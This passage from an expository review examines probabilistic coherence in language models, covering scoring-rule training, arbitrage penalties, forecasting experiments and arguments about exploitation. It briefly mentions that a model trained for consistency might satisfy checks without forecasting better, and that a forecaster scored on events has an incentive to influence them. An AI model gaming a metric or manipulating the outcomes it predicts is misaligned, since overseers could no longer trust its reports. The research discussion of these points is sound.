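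Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy across fifteen models. More capable models may simply be better at both, as Paleka and colleagues acknowledge for their own results. General ability doesn't seem to fully explain the relationship in Paleka and colleagues' data, because errors on a broad test of academic knowledge correlated with Brier scores at only 0.55 and 0.38 on the same two sets of questions. That comparison involves few forecasters and only one measure of ability.

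Larger gaps also went with larger errors within each of the seven models that Potash tested, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62, so differences in general ability between models can't explain the connection. Some of this is inevitable, since two conflicting answers can't both be right. An inconsistency is therefore a useful warning of error, but it doesn't show which answer is less accurate. The probability implied by a model's other answers was closer to the truth than its direct answer in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model.

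Making a forecaster more consistent does not necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a system that asks a model a question along with related ones, adjusts the answers until they are coherent, and reports the adjusted answer to the original question. With GPT-4o mini, the system improved consistency on the checks it used for the adjustment, but it did not reliably improve forecast accuracy or consistency on other checks.

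The dominance theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only the total score across related questions. Suppose a model gives a true claim 0.8 and its negation 0.4, so the second answer implies 0.6 for the claim. A coherent compromise of about 0.7 has a better total score across the two questions, but someone who asks only about the claim gets a worse forecast than the original 0.8.

### Competing explanations

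Random variation is the simplest explanation for conflicts between answers in separate conversations. It seems to account for much of the conflict in some models, such as GLM 5.3, but it does not explain the conflicts in GPT-OSS-120B. When Andrews and Sarkar asked that model each question five times, 95% of the answers were identical in all five passes, and averaging the answers improved coherence only modestly.

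The same result counts against two other explanations for that model's conflicting answers. Goldstein's mechanism requires the model to spread its probability over several numbers, but a model that writes the same number five times in a row has almost certainly concentrated its probability on that number. The other explanation is that the model happens to use different considerations in each conversation, but then repeating a question should also change the answer. The conflicts seem to come from the form of the question, with each form reliably leading to its own answer. Jev's probabilities also support this, since they changed by 0.06 on average when Li and colleagues described the same event as "not X" instead of "Y or Z".

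A model might store a coherent set of credences but report them with distortions that depend on the wording. The hidden number that Smolin and Wilder inferred fits this view, at least for one claim at a time. But the view must also explain why the distortions nearly vanish when related questions appear together. The natural explanation is that the model adjusts its numbers to fit the relations between the questions, which it could do without storing a coherent set.

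A simpler explanation is that these models work out an answer to each question when it arrives, and are good at making answers agree when the answers appear in the same context. The second ability may be little more than keeping the numbers consistent, which does not correct a wrong first answer.

The results for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 limit how far this account applies. Their separate answers nearly agreed, and not just because they were all correct. GPT-6.1 Sol's average error against the true probabilities was 0.34 in log-odds, about four times its average gap, so its answers were closer to one another than to the truth. It may have interpreted a word like "usually" in about the same way in every call. That requires a stable method but no stored credence about the textile plant, which Potash had invented for the test. Questions about real events are harder to answer consistently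 by method alone, because the prompt doesn't contain all the evidence and the model has to draw on what it learned in training in each conversation.

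## What training on scoring rules does to coherence

The accuracy argument suggests that pretraining should make language models coherent. Pretraining minimises the average log score, which is strictly proper, so a model gets the best expected score by giving the true conditional probability of each next token. Those probabilities all come from one distribution, so they are coherent. On this view, incoherence is a kind of inaccuracy that training already removes, so nobody needs to check a model for contradictions or bet against it.

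The log score lends this prediction some force because it penalises every error. Suppose that a passage continues with "yes" with probability p and with "no" otherwise, and that the model gives "yes" a probability of q. Its expected penalty exceeds the lowest possible one by

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This excess, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when q equals p and grows as q moves away from p in either direction, so training pushes q toward p from any other value. If p is 0.55 and q is 0.6, the excess is about 0.005.

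The prediction is most convincing when training scores forecasts against events. Suppose a model must answer both "Will it rain?" and "Will it stay dry?", and the chance of rain given the model's information is p. Its best answers are p and 1 − p, which add up to 1.

### What the prediction requires

Training has to score the answers to both questions. If it scores only forecasts of rain, the answer about dry weather doesn't affect the penalty and improves only if the network generalises from one question to the other.

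Both questions must also come with the same information. Suppose that it rains on half of all days but on 70% of days when the barometer falls. If a model is told that the barometer is falling when asked about rain, but is told nothing about the barometer when asked about dry weather, it gets the best expected score by answering 0.7 and 0.5. Each answer is the true probability given the information the model had, but the two add up to 1.2.

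The network must be able to represent the optimum. Checking the coherence of many compound claims is intractable in general, so a network with fixed computation per answer is unlikely to get all of them right. Dragonevskiy attributes contradictions within a single context to such limits rather than to the training objective.

Finally, there must be enough data, because training reveals outcomes, not the probabilities behind them. If a model learns about rain from 100 days and about dry weather from 100 different days, and the true chance of each is 50%, each observed frequency will typically be off by about 0.05, and their sum will typically differ from 1 by about 0.07. When a question appears only once, complete certainty in whatever happened gets the lowest penalty, so a model that fits its training data too closely becomes overconfident on new questions.

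A model trained on a strictly proper score can still become less well calibrated as it does more computation. In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) trained a model that runs its input through the same layers up to eight times and gives probabilities for a list of options after each pass. They scored every pass with the sum of the log score and the Brier score. On test questions, the calibration error rose from 0.082 after three passes to 0.093 after eight, because the model's confidence kept rising after its answers had settled.

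### A better point and the path to it

Accuracy dominance supports the prediction less than it might seem to. The theorem guarantees that an incoherent agent has better credences available, but not that training will move the agent towards them. Each training step changes the network's parameters to lower the penalty on the current batch of questions, and this need not make the network more coherent.

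Suppose the chance of rain is 0.8 and an agent has coherent credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain. A training step that scores only the credence in rain might raise it to 0.64. This makes the agent more accurate, lowering its expected Brier penalty for that credence from 0.2 to about 0.186, but less coherent, because its credences now add up to 1.04.

A matching step on the other question would lower 0.4 to 0.36 and restore coherence. With steps of this size, each round removes a fifth of any excess if training scores both questions equally often. The prediction therefore holds in this simple case, where training can adjust each credence without changing the other.

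A network uses the same parameters to give its probabilities of rain and of no rain, so a training step on one question also changes the answer to the other. If the network represents negation well, raising the probability of rain lowers the probability of no rain. If its answers depend mostly on the words the two questions share, both probabilities may rise. Either can happen under the same scoring rule, so knowing that the rule is proper isn't enough to predict which will.

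Dragonevskiy found that a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, became more accurate but less coherent after 1,000 steps of training with the log score on factual yes-or-no questions. The training objective had no term linking related claims. The model's accuracy on new facts rose from 55% to 86%, but the median arbitrage profit on pairs made of a claim and its negation also rose, from 0.237 to 0.331. The two probabilities in a pair should sum to 1, and the typical pair's sum was off by 0.47 before training and 0.66 after.

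In a second experiment with ten training runs, the increase for negation was smaller than the variation between runs. The increase for transitivity (if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C) was clear, from 0.004 to 0.020. The models were small and the task was narrow, but the results show that log-score training can greatly improve accuracy without improving coherence.

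### Why leftover incoherence is cheap

Even when training pushes towards coherence, the pressure weakens as the errors shrink, because small errors add very little to the penalty. If credences in a claim and its negation are each 0.05 too high, as in the earlier rain example, making them coherent lowers the summed Brier penalty by only 0.005. If each is 0.01 too high, the reduction is only 0.0002.

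Random outcomes can easily hide such a weak signal. If a credence in rain is 0.6 and the true chance is 0.55, the slope of the Brier penalty pushes the credence up with a strength of 0.8 when it rains and down with a strength of 1.2 when it doesn't. The pushes average 0.1 downwards, with a standard deviation of about 1. It takes about 100 such questions for the average push to be as large as its standard error, and about 2,500 if the credence is off by 0.01 instead of 0.05.

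This helps explain why the models that Andrews and Sarkar tested differed so much more in arbitrage profit than in Brier score. The average profit against the least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, was about 0.2. Making its 14 probabilities coherent is therefore certain to lower its total Brier penalty by at least 0.2² = 0.04 on average, but only by about 0.003 per question. If most of the error lies in a few answers, a bettor can make a large profit from a forecaster with a respectable score.

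The log score is stricter about claims that are nearly certain, where a small change in probability can be a large change in odds. But pretraining averages the score over every token in the corpus, and the score on most tokens doesn't depend on the probabilities the model assigns to a claim and its negation.

### Two authors who disagree

In the cases so far, the optimum has been coherent but hard to reach. But Dragonevskiy proves that the exact optimum of the log score can be incoherent across different phrasings of the same question, even with unlimited data and a perfect network.

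A corpus might consist of writing by two art critics who discuss a certain painting equally often. One always says it is a forgery and the other always says it is genuine, so each is consistent. The first writes formally 80% of the time and casually the rest, and the second does the reverse. The forgery claim therefore appears in 80% of the formal passages but only 20% of the casual ones.

The log score is lowest when the model reproduces these frequencies. It then gives a credence of 0.8 that the painting is a forgery when asked formally, and 0.2 when asked casually. Within each style the model is coherent, because its credences in forgery and non-forgery sum to 1. But a trader can sell the model a one-dollar ticket on forgery for 80 cents in formal language and buy the same ticket back for 20 cents in casual language. The payouts cancel, so the trader keeps 60 cents whether or not the painting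 is a forgery. If each author uses their favoured style with probability (1 + ρ)/2, the model's two credences are (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2, and the trader gains ρ dollars by selling a one-dollar ticket and buying it back.

Training would even make a consistent model inconsistent. A model that answered 0.5 in both styles would have an expected log penalty of 0.693 each time a critic gave a verdict, while the inconsistent model's is 0.500.

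This is compatible with the dominance theorem, because the theorem is about a different score. Suppose the model is scored on whether the painting really is a forgery. Credences of 0.8 and 0.2 in the claim that it is have a total Brier penalty of 0.68 whatever the answer, while credences of 0.5 and 0.5 have a total penalty of 0.5. The consistent model is therefore certain to be more accurate about the painting. Pretraining doesn't reward this, because it scores the model on what the critics wrote.

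One objection is that the model has done nothing wrong, because style in this corpus is real evidence about who is writing, and a good reasoner uses all its evidence. Dragonevskiy accepts this, but replies that a user's casual phrasing is not evidence about the painting, and that the log score gives the model no information about which differences in wording its users will treat as irrelevant. He attributes the problem to the mismatch between simulating a corpus, which pretraining rewards, and answering questions.

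He concludes that more data or a larger network can't close the gap, and that only an extra term comparing answers across contexts can. The first part follows from the theorem. The second is too strong in general, because a score based on whether the painting really is a forgery would have the same optimum in both styles if the phrasing of the questions was unrelated to the answers. Such a score may not be enough in practice, since adding a Brier penalty on claims with known truth values did not reduce disagreement between question formats in his experiments.

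Real models show a pattern like the one in the theorem. Dragonevskiy asked four small models the same questions in a Russian yes-or-no format and an English true-or-false format. Within a format, the median arbitrage profit was at most 0.024, partly because the larger Qwen models were nearly certain about almost everything. Between the two formats, the average profit was 0.151 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.021 for the 3B version and 0.064 for the 7B version. He noticed this pattern only after the experiment and says it doesn't test the theorem. These models had also been trained further after pretraining, so pretraining may not be the cause.

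### Rewards for correct answers

A reward for correct answers alone, which is usual in reinforcement learning, gives a model no reason to state its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, compared it with a reward that also includes a Brier term. The model writes an answer and its confidence q that the answer is right, and receives

reward = c − (q − c)²,

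where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

If an answer has probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, and the expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This increases with p, so the model does best to give the answer most likely to be right and to state its confidence honestly. If it instead gives an answer that is certain to be wrong and states a confidence of 0, it avoids any penalty from the second term but gets a total reward of 0.

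The log score can't simply replace the Brier term. If a model honestly reports its probability p of being right, its expected reward would be p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is −0.19 when p is 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer stated with zero confidence gets 0, so the model would do better to give one whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues show that the method works for proper scores whose penalties are bounded.

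They trained Qwen2.5-7B with each reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often lack the information needed to answer. The table also gives average results on six other sets of questions.

| Reward | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
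|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The correctness reward reduced calibration error on HotpotQA but increased it on the other datasets. Even on HotpotQA, the model remained badly overconfident, and its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Adding the Brier term nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. Asking the correctness-trained model to reason about its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

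The Brier term also affected coherence, although the reward never compared two answers. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, averaged the model's confidence in each distinct answer, and added up the averages. Since only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 1. After training with the Brier term, the totals on HotpotQA clustered closely around 1. On unfamiliar questions they were often above 1, but closer to it than after training on correctness alone.

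The accuracy argument predicts this result. If the confidence in each answer matches the chance that the answer is right, confidences in rival answers can't add up to more than 1. The effect was strongest on questions similar to those scored in training.

The goals of accuracy and calibration may still conflict during training, before a network reaches the optimum. Sarfati and colleagues describe a method called DCPO, whose developers found that combining the two goals in one reward can push the network's parameters in opposite directions. DCPO therefore optimises the tokens that express confidence separately from the reasoning.

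### Training on forecasts

Forecasting is closer to the setting the accuracy argument describes, because events in the world determine the score. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus and about 52,000 questions they generated from news articles, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine by a given date. For each news question, the model had to name an outcome and state its probability.

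They began with a score equal to Damani and colleagues' whole reward, and found that it discouraged guesses on hard questions. An honest guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.01, hardly more than not guessing. A model trained this way answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Adding another point for each correct answer raises the expected score of the same guess to 0.11 without changing which stated confidence scores best, and this reduced the "Unknown" answers to about 4%.

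Chandak and colleagues then applied the ten consistency checks and both measures from Paleka and colleagues, using questions about events up to 2028. The table shows results for six of the checks and the overall averages. Lower figures mean greater consistency.

| Check | Log-market profit, before | After training | Sampling-based measure, before | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A claim and one it entails | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.048 | 0.029 |
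| "A and B" | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.063 | 0.037 |
| Paraphrase | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.157 | 0.131 |
| Conditional probability | 0.039 | 0.033 | 0.227 | 0.222 |
| "A or B" | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.094 | 0.120 |
| Negation | 0.043 | 0.063 | 0.198 | 0.271 |
| All ten checks | 0.031 | 0.026 | 0.172 | 0.165 |

Overall, consistency improved by about 15% on the first measure and 4% on the second, although the reward contained no term for consistency. The paper's main text gives improvements of 44% and 19%, which do not match these detailed results.

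Performance on the simplest check declined markedly, which the average does not show. A trader could make a log-market profit of 0.043 if a model gave a claim and its negation 60% each, and 0.063 if it gave them about 62% each. One possible reason for the decline is that nearly all the training questions were open-ended, so the reward rarely depended on the probability of a yes-or-no claim, and never on whether that probability agreed with the one for its negation. The number of news excerpts in each prompt also varied at random from zero to five, so related questions could come with different information.

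The improvement on the other checks modestly supports the accuracy-based prediction. Chandak and colleagues compared only the original model with the final one, so the gain could have come from the Brier term, general practice at forecasting, or both.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used the log score as the reward. They trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes became known only after the model's knowledge cutoff, and restricted it to news published before each forecast date. The log score is safe here because the question fixes the event, so the model can't increase its reward by choosing a worse answer to be scored on.

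On 293 Metaculus questions, training improved the model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 and reduced its calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model improved the Brier score only to 0.239. The trained model also beat Qwen3-235B, which is about seven times as large and scored 0.211.

This experiment comes closest of all these to the conditions of the accuracy argument, because it used a strictly proper score and real outcomes. Turtel and colleagues found that such training improves forecasts considerably, but they measured only accuracy and calibration, so their results don't show whether the model would give compatible answers to a question and its negation.

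### An objective with a single coherent optimum

A more ambitious approach is to design the objective so that only a coherent predictor can minimise it. The research organisation LawZero proposes this for its Scientist AI, a system meant to predict without pursuing goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) starts with a prior distribution over possible causal models of the world and conditions it on a fixed dataset. The resulting posterior assigns a probability to every claim the system might be asked about. The training objective must be zero for a predictor that matches this posterior on every query and positive for any other. Since the posterior is a single probability distribution, its answers to different questions are coherent.

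The design also addresses the problem of the two critics. Before training, a process called contextualization labels most text as a record that someone said something. The system then treats "the critic wrote that the painting is a forgery" as an observed fact and "the painting is a forgery" as a separate claim whose truth it must infer. It can predict that a formal review has an 80% chance of calling the painting a forgery and still have a single credence, perhaps 0.5, that the painting is forged.

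During training, a second component called the Explainer proposes unobserved claims that might explain the data. If the data contain an assertion, one of these claims must be that the assertion is true. The predictor assigns probabilities to the claims and to the data given the claims, and the objective penalises it if these probabilities conflict. Potash, whose seven models were not trained this way, says the predictor's direct answer to a question is meant to agree with the answer it reaches by averaging over possible explanations.

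Bengio and colleagues also prohibit any training signal that depends on the consequences of releasing a prediction. A forecaster scored on events it can influence has an incentive to make those events easier to predict, and the prohibition removes that incentive.

The proposal is a set of requirements, not yet a finished algorithm, and training may not reach the optimum even if the optimum is good. Bengio and colleagues assume without proof that with more computation the predictor approaches the posterior on all but a vanishing share of the questions it will face. They accept that in practice it will never represent a consistent distribution exactly, and that its quick, direct answers may be incoherent. Averaging over explanations is partly meant to correct this.

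Another assumption is that the system will treat different wordings of a claim as the same claim. Each sentence names its own variable, so the system must learn from data that two sentences mean the same thing. Bengio and colleagues recommend testing any implementation with paraphrases, translations and contradictory claims.

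## What pressure from exploitation does to coherence

Training on scoring rules can leave incoherence in place because small contradictions add little to the penalty. An opponent who notices a contradiction can cause much larger losses by exploiting it repeatedly. If a model pays 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and 50 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't, a trader can sell it the pair a thousand times and make $100. The betting foundation therefore leads to the prediction that designers, markets or the artificial agents themselves will remove exploitable incoherence, because agents that have it lose resources.

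Steve Omohundro made an early version of this argument in 2007 and 2008. He claimed that any system that doesn't maximise expected utility has "vulnerabilities" that make it lose resources for nothing in return. These losses can happen without a bookmaker. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky describes someone with circular preferences among cities, who wastes a lot of time on taxi rides as a result.

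*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) describes three pressures on advanced systems. Developers work to make systems more capable, companies keep the capable ones and drop the rest, and AI will probably help build better AI. If being exploitable makes a system less capable, all three pressures should make systems less exploitable, even if nobody involved knows about Dutch books. Earlier versions of the argument relied on agents rewriting their own code to protect themselves, which Bales considers less certain.

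Exploitation also gives quick feedback, since a trader can lock in a profit today from contradictory forecasts about 2050.

### What the theorems cover

The argument concludes that advanced AI systems will act as if they maximise expected utility, which requires their preferences to satisfy certain axioms as well as their credences to be coherent. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley objects that no theorem supports this conclusion. The standard theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent acts as if it maximises expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms, but it is not about losses. The complete class theorem is about policies that are worse than an available alternative, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

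Thornley accepts that the Dutch book theorems concern sure losses, and points out that they restrict only an agent's credences. They can therefore support a prediction about credences. But the prediction also depends on whether agents will bet at their credences against opponents who can exploit them, which is uncertain.

One commenter answered Thornley with a small theorem about preferences. Suppose an agent has a price for moving from any situation to any other, and no circuit of moves costs it money overall. Then it can't be willing to pay to move from A to B and from B to C, and also willing to return from C to A for free. Thornley agreed that this was a theorem but replied that it rules out only cycles, and that expected utility requires much more. The theorem also assumes, as the commenter acknowledged, that the agent can compare every pair of situations.

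### Incomplete preferences and memory

Completeness says that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley describes another possibility, which he calls a preferential gap. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot if a dollar is added to it, but someone with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have no preference when the egg comes with a dollar.

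Credences that are ranges create gaps in an agent's preferences. An agent whose credence in rain is 0.4 to 0.6 may have no preference between 50 cents and a ticket that pays one dollar if it rains, or between the ticket and 49 cents. If it chooses arbitrarily between them, it might swap 50 cents for the ticket, then swap the ticket for 49 cents, and end up a cent poorer.

Thornley proposes a policy for the agent: never choose an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. The agent therefore refuses the 49 cents because it has already given up 50. It has no preference between 49 cents and the ticket, so refusing leaves it no worse off by its own standards. Thornley argues that the policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences if those preferences are transitive, the agent knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices.

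The same policy would stop an agent from declining both of Elga's bets, if the agent counts the pair as an option it has turned down. Declining the first bet gives up the certain $5 from taking both, so the policy forbids the agent to decline the second and finish with nothing. Even if Elga is right that rationality doesn't require such a policy, designers can build agents that follow it, so his objection has little force against a prediction about how agents will behave.

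John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that incomplete preferences won't last. They treat an agent with such preferences as a committee whose members each have complete preferences. Suppose one possible trade would help the first member a lot and hurt the second a little, and another would do the reverse. If each member vetoes the trade that hurts it, both miss a gain they could have had by agreeing in advance to accept both trades. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that the members will make such contracts, and that the contracts will complete the committee's preferences.

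Thornley replied, in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, that this considers only one decision rule, in which each member short-sightedly vetoes any trade that looks worse to it than the current position. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) offers theorems to support his view that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid choosing dominated strategies. A critic commenting on that work thought the proposed agent simply completes its preferences at the start instead of along the way.

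This dispute matters less for credences than for preferences in general. Incomplete preferences can justify a wide range of credences, but not ranges that contradict each other, such as 0.6 to 0.7 for rain and 0.5 to 0.6 for no rain. Memory is a more important way to avoid exploitation. An agent with incoherent credences can remember its earlier bets and refuse any ticket that would complete a sure loss, like the non-probabilist Pruss describes. A company could get the same protection from a program that checks a model's total holdings before each trade. In both cases the sure losses stop but the credences stay incoherent. Exploitation puts pressure on trades, so it makes credences coherent only when changing them is the easiest way to fix the trades.

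### What immunity costs

Bales suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds, but he rejects the prediction for other reasons. One is that nobody has found a way to force a sure loss on an agent that violates the continuity axiom. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some outcome, and still pay a penny when the risk is 0.1% or smaller. This is odd, but the agent avoids a risk each time it pays.

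Bales's main objection is that full immunity to exploitation may not be worth what an agent must give up to get it. Company boards face strong competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can leave them open to exploitation. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board's preferences are circular even though no member's are. Bales infers that either this weakness does companies little harm or the benefits of majority voting outweigh the harm.

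Immunity to exploitation has limited benefits, because an opponent can exploit an agent only if they know about its weakness, want to use it and can make the necessary trades. Coherence also doesn't protect an agent from fraud, threats or better-informed investors, so developers might gain more by teaching a system about the stock market than by perfecting its preferences. Maximising expected utility exactly would also take an intractable amount of computation for an agent that represents the world in fine detail.

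Bales ends with the weaker claim that competition will push AI systems towards immunity to exploitation, especially in situations they meet often and where the risk is serious. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, had already argued for a force rather than a guarantee. For credences, this suggests that a model that sets prices in a busy market will become coherent about the claims people trade there but may remain incoherent about everything else.

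### Models that have never met a bookmaker

Ordinary training applies no such pressure. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that the standard objectives score each answer separately, so they penalize a contradiction only through the errors in the individual answers.

The profits that Andrews and Sarkar calculated are also hypothetical, because nobody could trade against the forecasts they collected. Trading records from real prediction markets would be more direct evidence, but even a coherent model can lose money to traders who know more about the event, so only losses that would occur under every outcome are evidence of incoherence.

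If exploitation were the only route to coherence, current models should have incoherent preferences, but the evidence is mixed. Andrews reports that Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found that larger models mostly satisfy the expected utility axioms, though sometimes in pursuit of unappealing goals. Ajayi and colleagues (2026) found substantial incoherence in stress tests, so the strength of the earlier finding is in dispute. Andrews also cites Chadwick and colleagues (2025), who observed that a trader could exploit models' intransitive preferences with money pumps and their incoherent probabilities with Dutch books.

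In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments described by expected return and standard deviation. The models had to answer with a single token, so they couldn't reason first. Their choices were transitive or very nearly so, and they almost always rejected an investment that was worse on both measures. All twelve were risk averse, to different degrees.

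The strength of their preferences was less stable. Moving an option within the list could change the value a model assigned it, and adding a clearly inferior third option could change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two. These shifts affected choices only when the options were nearly equal in value, but a trader could still exploit them. Suppose a model values two assets equally, apart from an extra two cents for whichever is listed first. If the model holds the second asset, a trader who controls the order can charge it a cent to swap for the first, reverse the list so that the model's new asset is second, and charge it again.

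These models became nearly transitive even though nobody ran a money pump on them in training. The task probably helped, because each prompt gave two numbers for every option, and a model that weighs those numbers by the same rule each time will be transitive. There is no such fixed rule for forecasting real events.

### Repairing forecasts by arbitrage

A developer can also supply the missing arbitrageur. Paleka and colleagues tried this without any training. Their system, ArbitrageForecaster, adjusts a model's answers to related questions until they agree, moving them to the prices an arbitrageur would choose.

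The repaired answers aren't automatically consistent, even on the check used to repair them. Suppose a model gives a claim 0.5, a paraphrase of it 0.6, and a paraphrase of the paraphrase 0.7. The system compares the first two and reports about 0.55 for the claim. When asked about the first paraphrase, it compares the last two and reports about 0.65, so the two answers still disagree. Repeating the process reduces the gap, but when each check compares a pair of questions, every round doubles the number of answers needed, so four rounds take sixteen.

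With GPT-4o mini, consistency improved most for negation, less for paraphrases, and least for a check based on the law of total probability. Repairing paraphrases after negation didn't undo the improvement on negation. But the gains didn't reliably carry over to other checks or to accuracy, and Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained for consistency might learn to satisfy the measure without forecasting any better. For example, a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes all three checks. Paleka and colleagues suggest training against an adversary that looks for checks the model is likely to fail.

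### Arbitrage profit as a penalty

To apply Andrews's proposed penalty, a program would generate a set of events with known logical relations, such as combinations of rain in Boston and rain in New York, and ask the model for the probability of each. Training would then penalise the model by the largest profit a bettor could guarantee against its answers.

Unlike passing a list of separate checks, a profit of zero rules out every kind of incoherence in those answers. Andrews recommends asking each question in several wordings, so that disagreement between paraphrases counts as incoherence. Andrews also recommends giving the model a fixed role, because answers it gives as two different forecasters need not agree.

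Andrews extends the idea to preferences with a theorem by Sydney Afriat about shopping. Suppose apples cost $2 and loaves $1 on Monday, and a model buys four apples. On Tuesday the prices are reversed and it buys four loaves. It spends $16, but could have bought the same food for $8 by buying the loaves on Monday and the apples on Tuesday. No stable preference explains these choices, because on each day the model rejected the other day's purchase although it was cheaper. Afriat's index is the largest fraction to which the budgets can be shrunk so that the contradiction disappears. Here it is 0.5, and Andrews would penalise any shortfall below 1. He notes that GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 in a 2023 study, though with only two goods and few budgets, which makes the test easier to pass.

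A third penalty tests beliefs and preferences together, using how a model chooses to divide money among possible outcomes. Andrews stresses that none of these penalties can replace other training signals, because a model with absurd beliefs and a terrible utility function could still reduce all of them to zero.

### Training against a trader

In the experiment where log-score training made Qwen2.5-1.5B less coherent, Dragonevskiy also trained other copies of the model with an added penalty equal to the profit of a trader who could bet on two claims at a time. The trader exploited disagreement between a claim and its negation, and between the Russian and English formats of the same question.

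Four runs with this betting term cut the median profit on negation to 0.003, compared with 0.331 after training on the questions alone. But in half the runs, the profit fell because the model's credences stopped tracking the truth. The model answered 97.5% of questions about chains of comparisons correctly in one run that worked, but did no better than chance in the two that collapsed. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse. In one, every credence moved to 0.5, and in the other, credences became extreme and consistent but unrelated to the facts.

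This can happen because a trader who bets on a claim and its negation makes no profit when the two credences add up to 1. The betting term pulls the model towards the line where the credences sum to 1 but has no effect along it, so it doesn't favour credences of 0.9 and 0.1 over 0.5 and 0.5, or over 0.1 and 0.9. The ordinary question-answering loss was supposed to select among these pairs, but in half the runs it wasn't enough.

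Dragonevskiy then added a Brier term for claims whose truth he knew, scoring both the claim and its negation. He also reduced the weight on the betting term and kept the best version of the model from each run. Eight of ten runs met his standard for stability, and one of the other two missed it by a single percentage point. In four more runs with the original betting weight, the model averaged 95% on the chain questions, so the lower weight wasn't the main reason for the improvement.

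A later experiment removed the betting term and kept the Brier term, which shows what each contributed. The table gives average profits on claims outside the training data.

| Training | Claim and negation | Across formats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Questions only (control) | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Questions and Brier term | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Questions, Brier term and betting term | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

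For negation, the Brier term alone removed more than half of the control's incoherence, as expected from the accuracy argument when training scores both answers. Adding the betting term removed almost all the rest. One likely reason is that the betting term's pull, unlike the Brier term's, doesn't weaken as the model approaches coherence. Across formats, the Brier term alone gave no improvement, so the whole gain came from the betting term. The model trained with both terms was slightly more accurate on new facts than the control (84.8% against 83.2%).

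The result gives the betting-based prediction limited support. Penalising contradictions made the model coherent without making it less accurate. But the penalty was a formula for the gap between two answers, and another formula that compared them might have worked as well. The experiment shows that training needs to compare answers as a trader does, which an ordinary score doesn't do.

Coherence also improved on some relations the trader never tested. The profit on transitivity, which involves three claims, fell from 0.0036 before fine-tuning to 0.0015, compared with 0.020 in the control. Dragonevskiy had predicted that training against bets on pairs would not help with triples. He now thinks the improvement depends on shared vocabulary, since the trader had bet on pairs of claims that used the same words, such as "older than". In the first experiment, without the Brier term, coherence on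 conjunctions did not clearly improve.

The training also worked with Phi-3.5-mini, a model from another family. Dragonevskiy tested this model on a negation that had not appeared in training, "it is false that" instead of "it is not the case that". The profit was 0.005 with the new wording, compared with 0.126 for the control, and practically zero with the familiar wording. The model had therefore learned something more general than a response to one phrase, but not a fully general rule.

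All these traders were given the relationships between claims in advance, but ordinary text doesn't come with that information. Dragonevskiy therefore trained a small network to choose the bets. It had to pick from four bets that could guarantee a profit and four decoys that could not, such as a claim paired with the negation of an unrelated one. The network received only the prices and superficial features such as shared words, and it learned to put 75% of its budget on the genuine bets, up from about half. The model trained against this network became about as coherent as one trained against the exact trader, although its accuracy on chains of comparisons was lower and less stable.

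### Coherent because certain

The method was less reliable on a larger model. In four runs with Qwen2.5-7B, the profit on negation fell from 0.118 to zero, and the profit across formats fell from 0.059 to 0.030. But in one run accuracy on new facts collapsed to 51%, and another run narrowly missed the stability standard. Halving the weight on the betting term or increasing the weight on the Brier term prevented the collapse in four more runs, two with each setting. These runs are too few to establish how common the problem is, but they suggest that each size of model needs its own balance between the two terms.

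Results from the 7B model also showed a problem with measuring coherence by profit. Before any of this training, profit within a single question format was near zero, at least partly because the model was nearly certain about almost everything. A model that is certain of a claim and certain that its negation is false is perfectly coherent, even if the claim is false.

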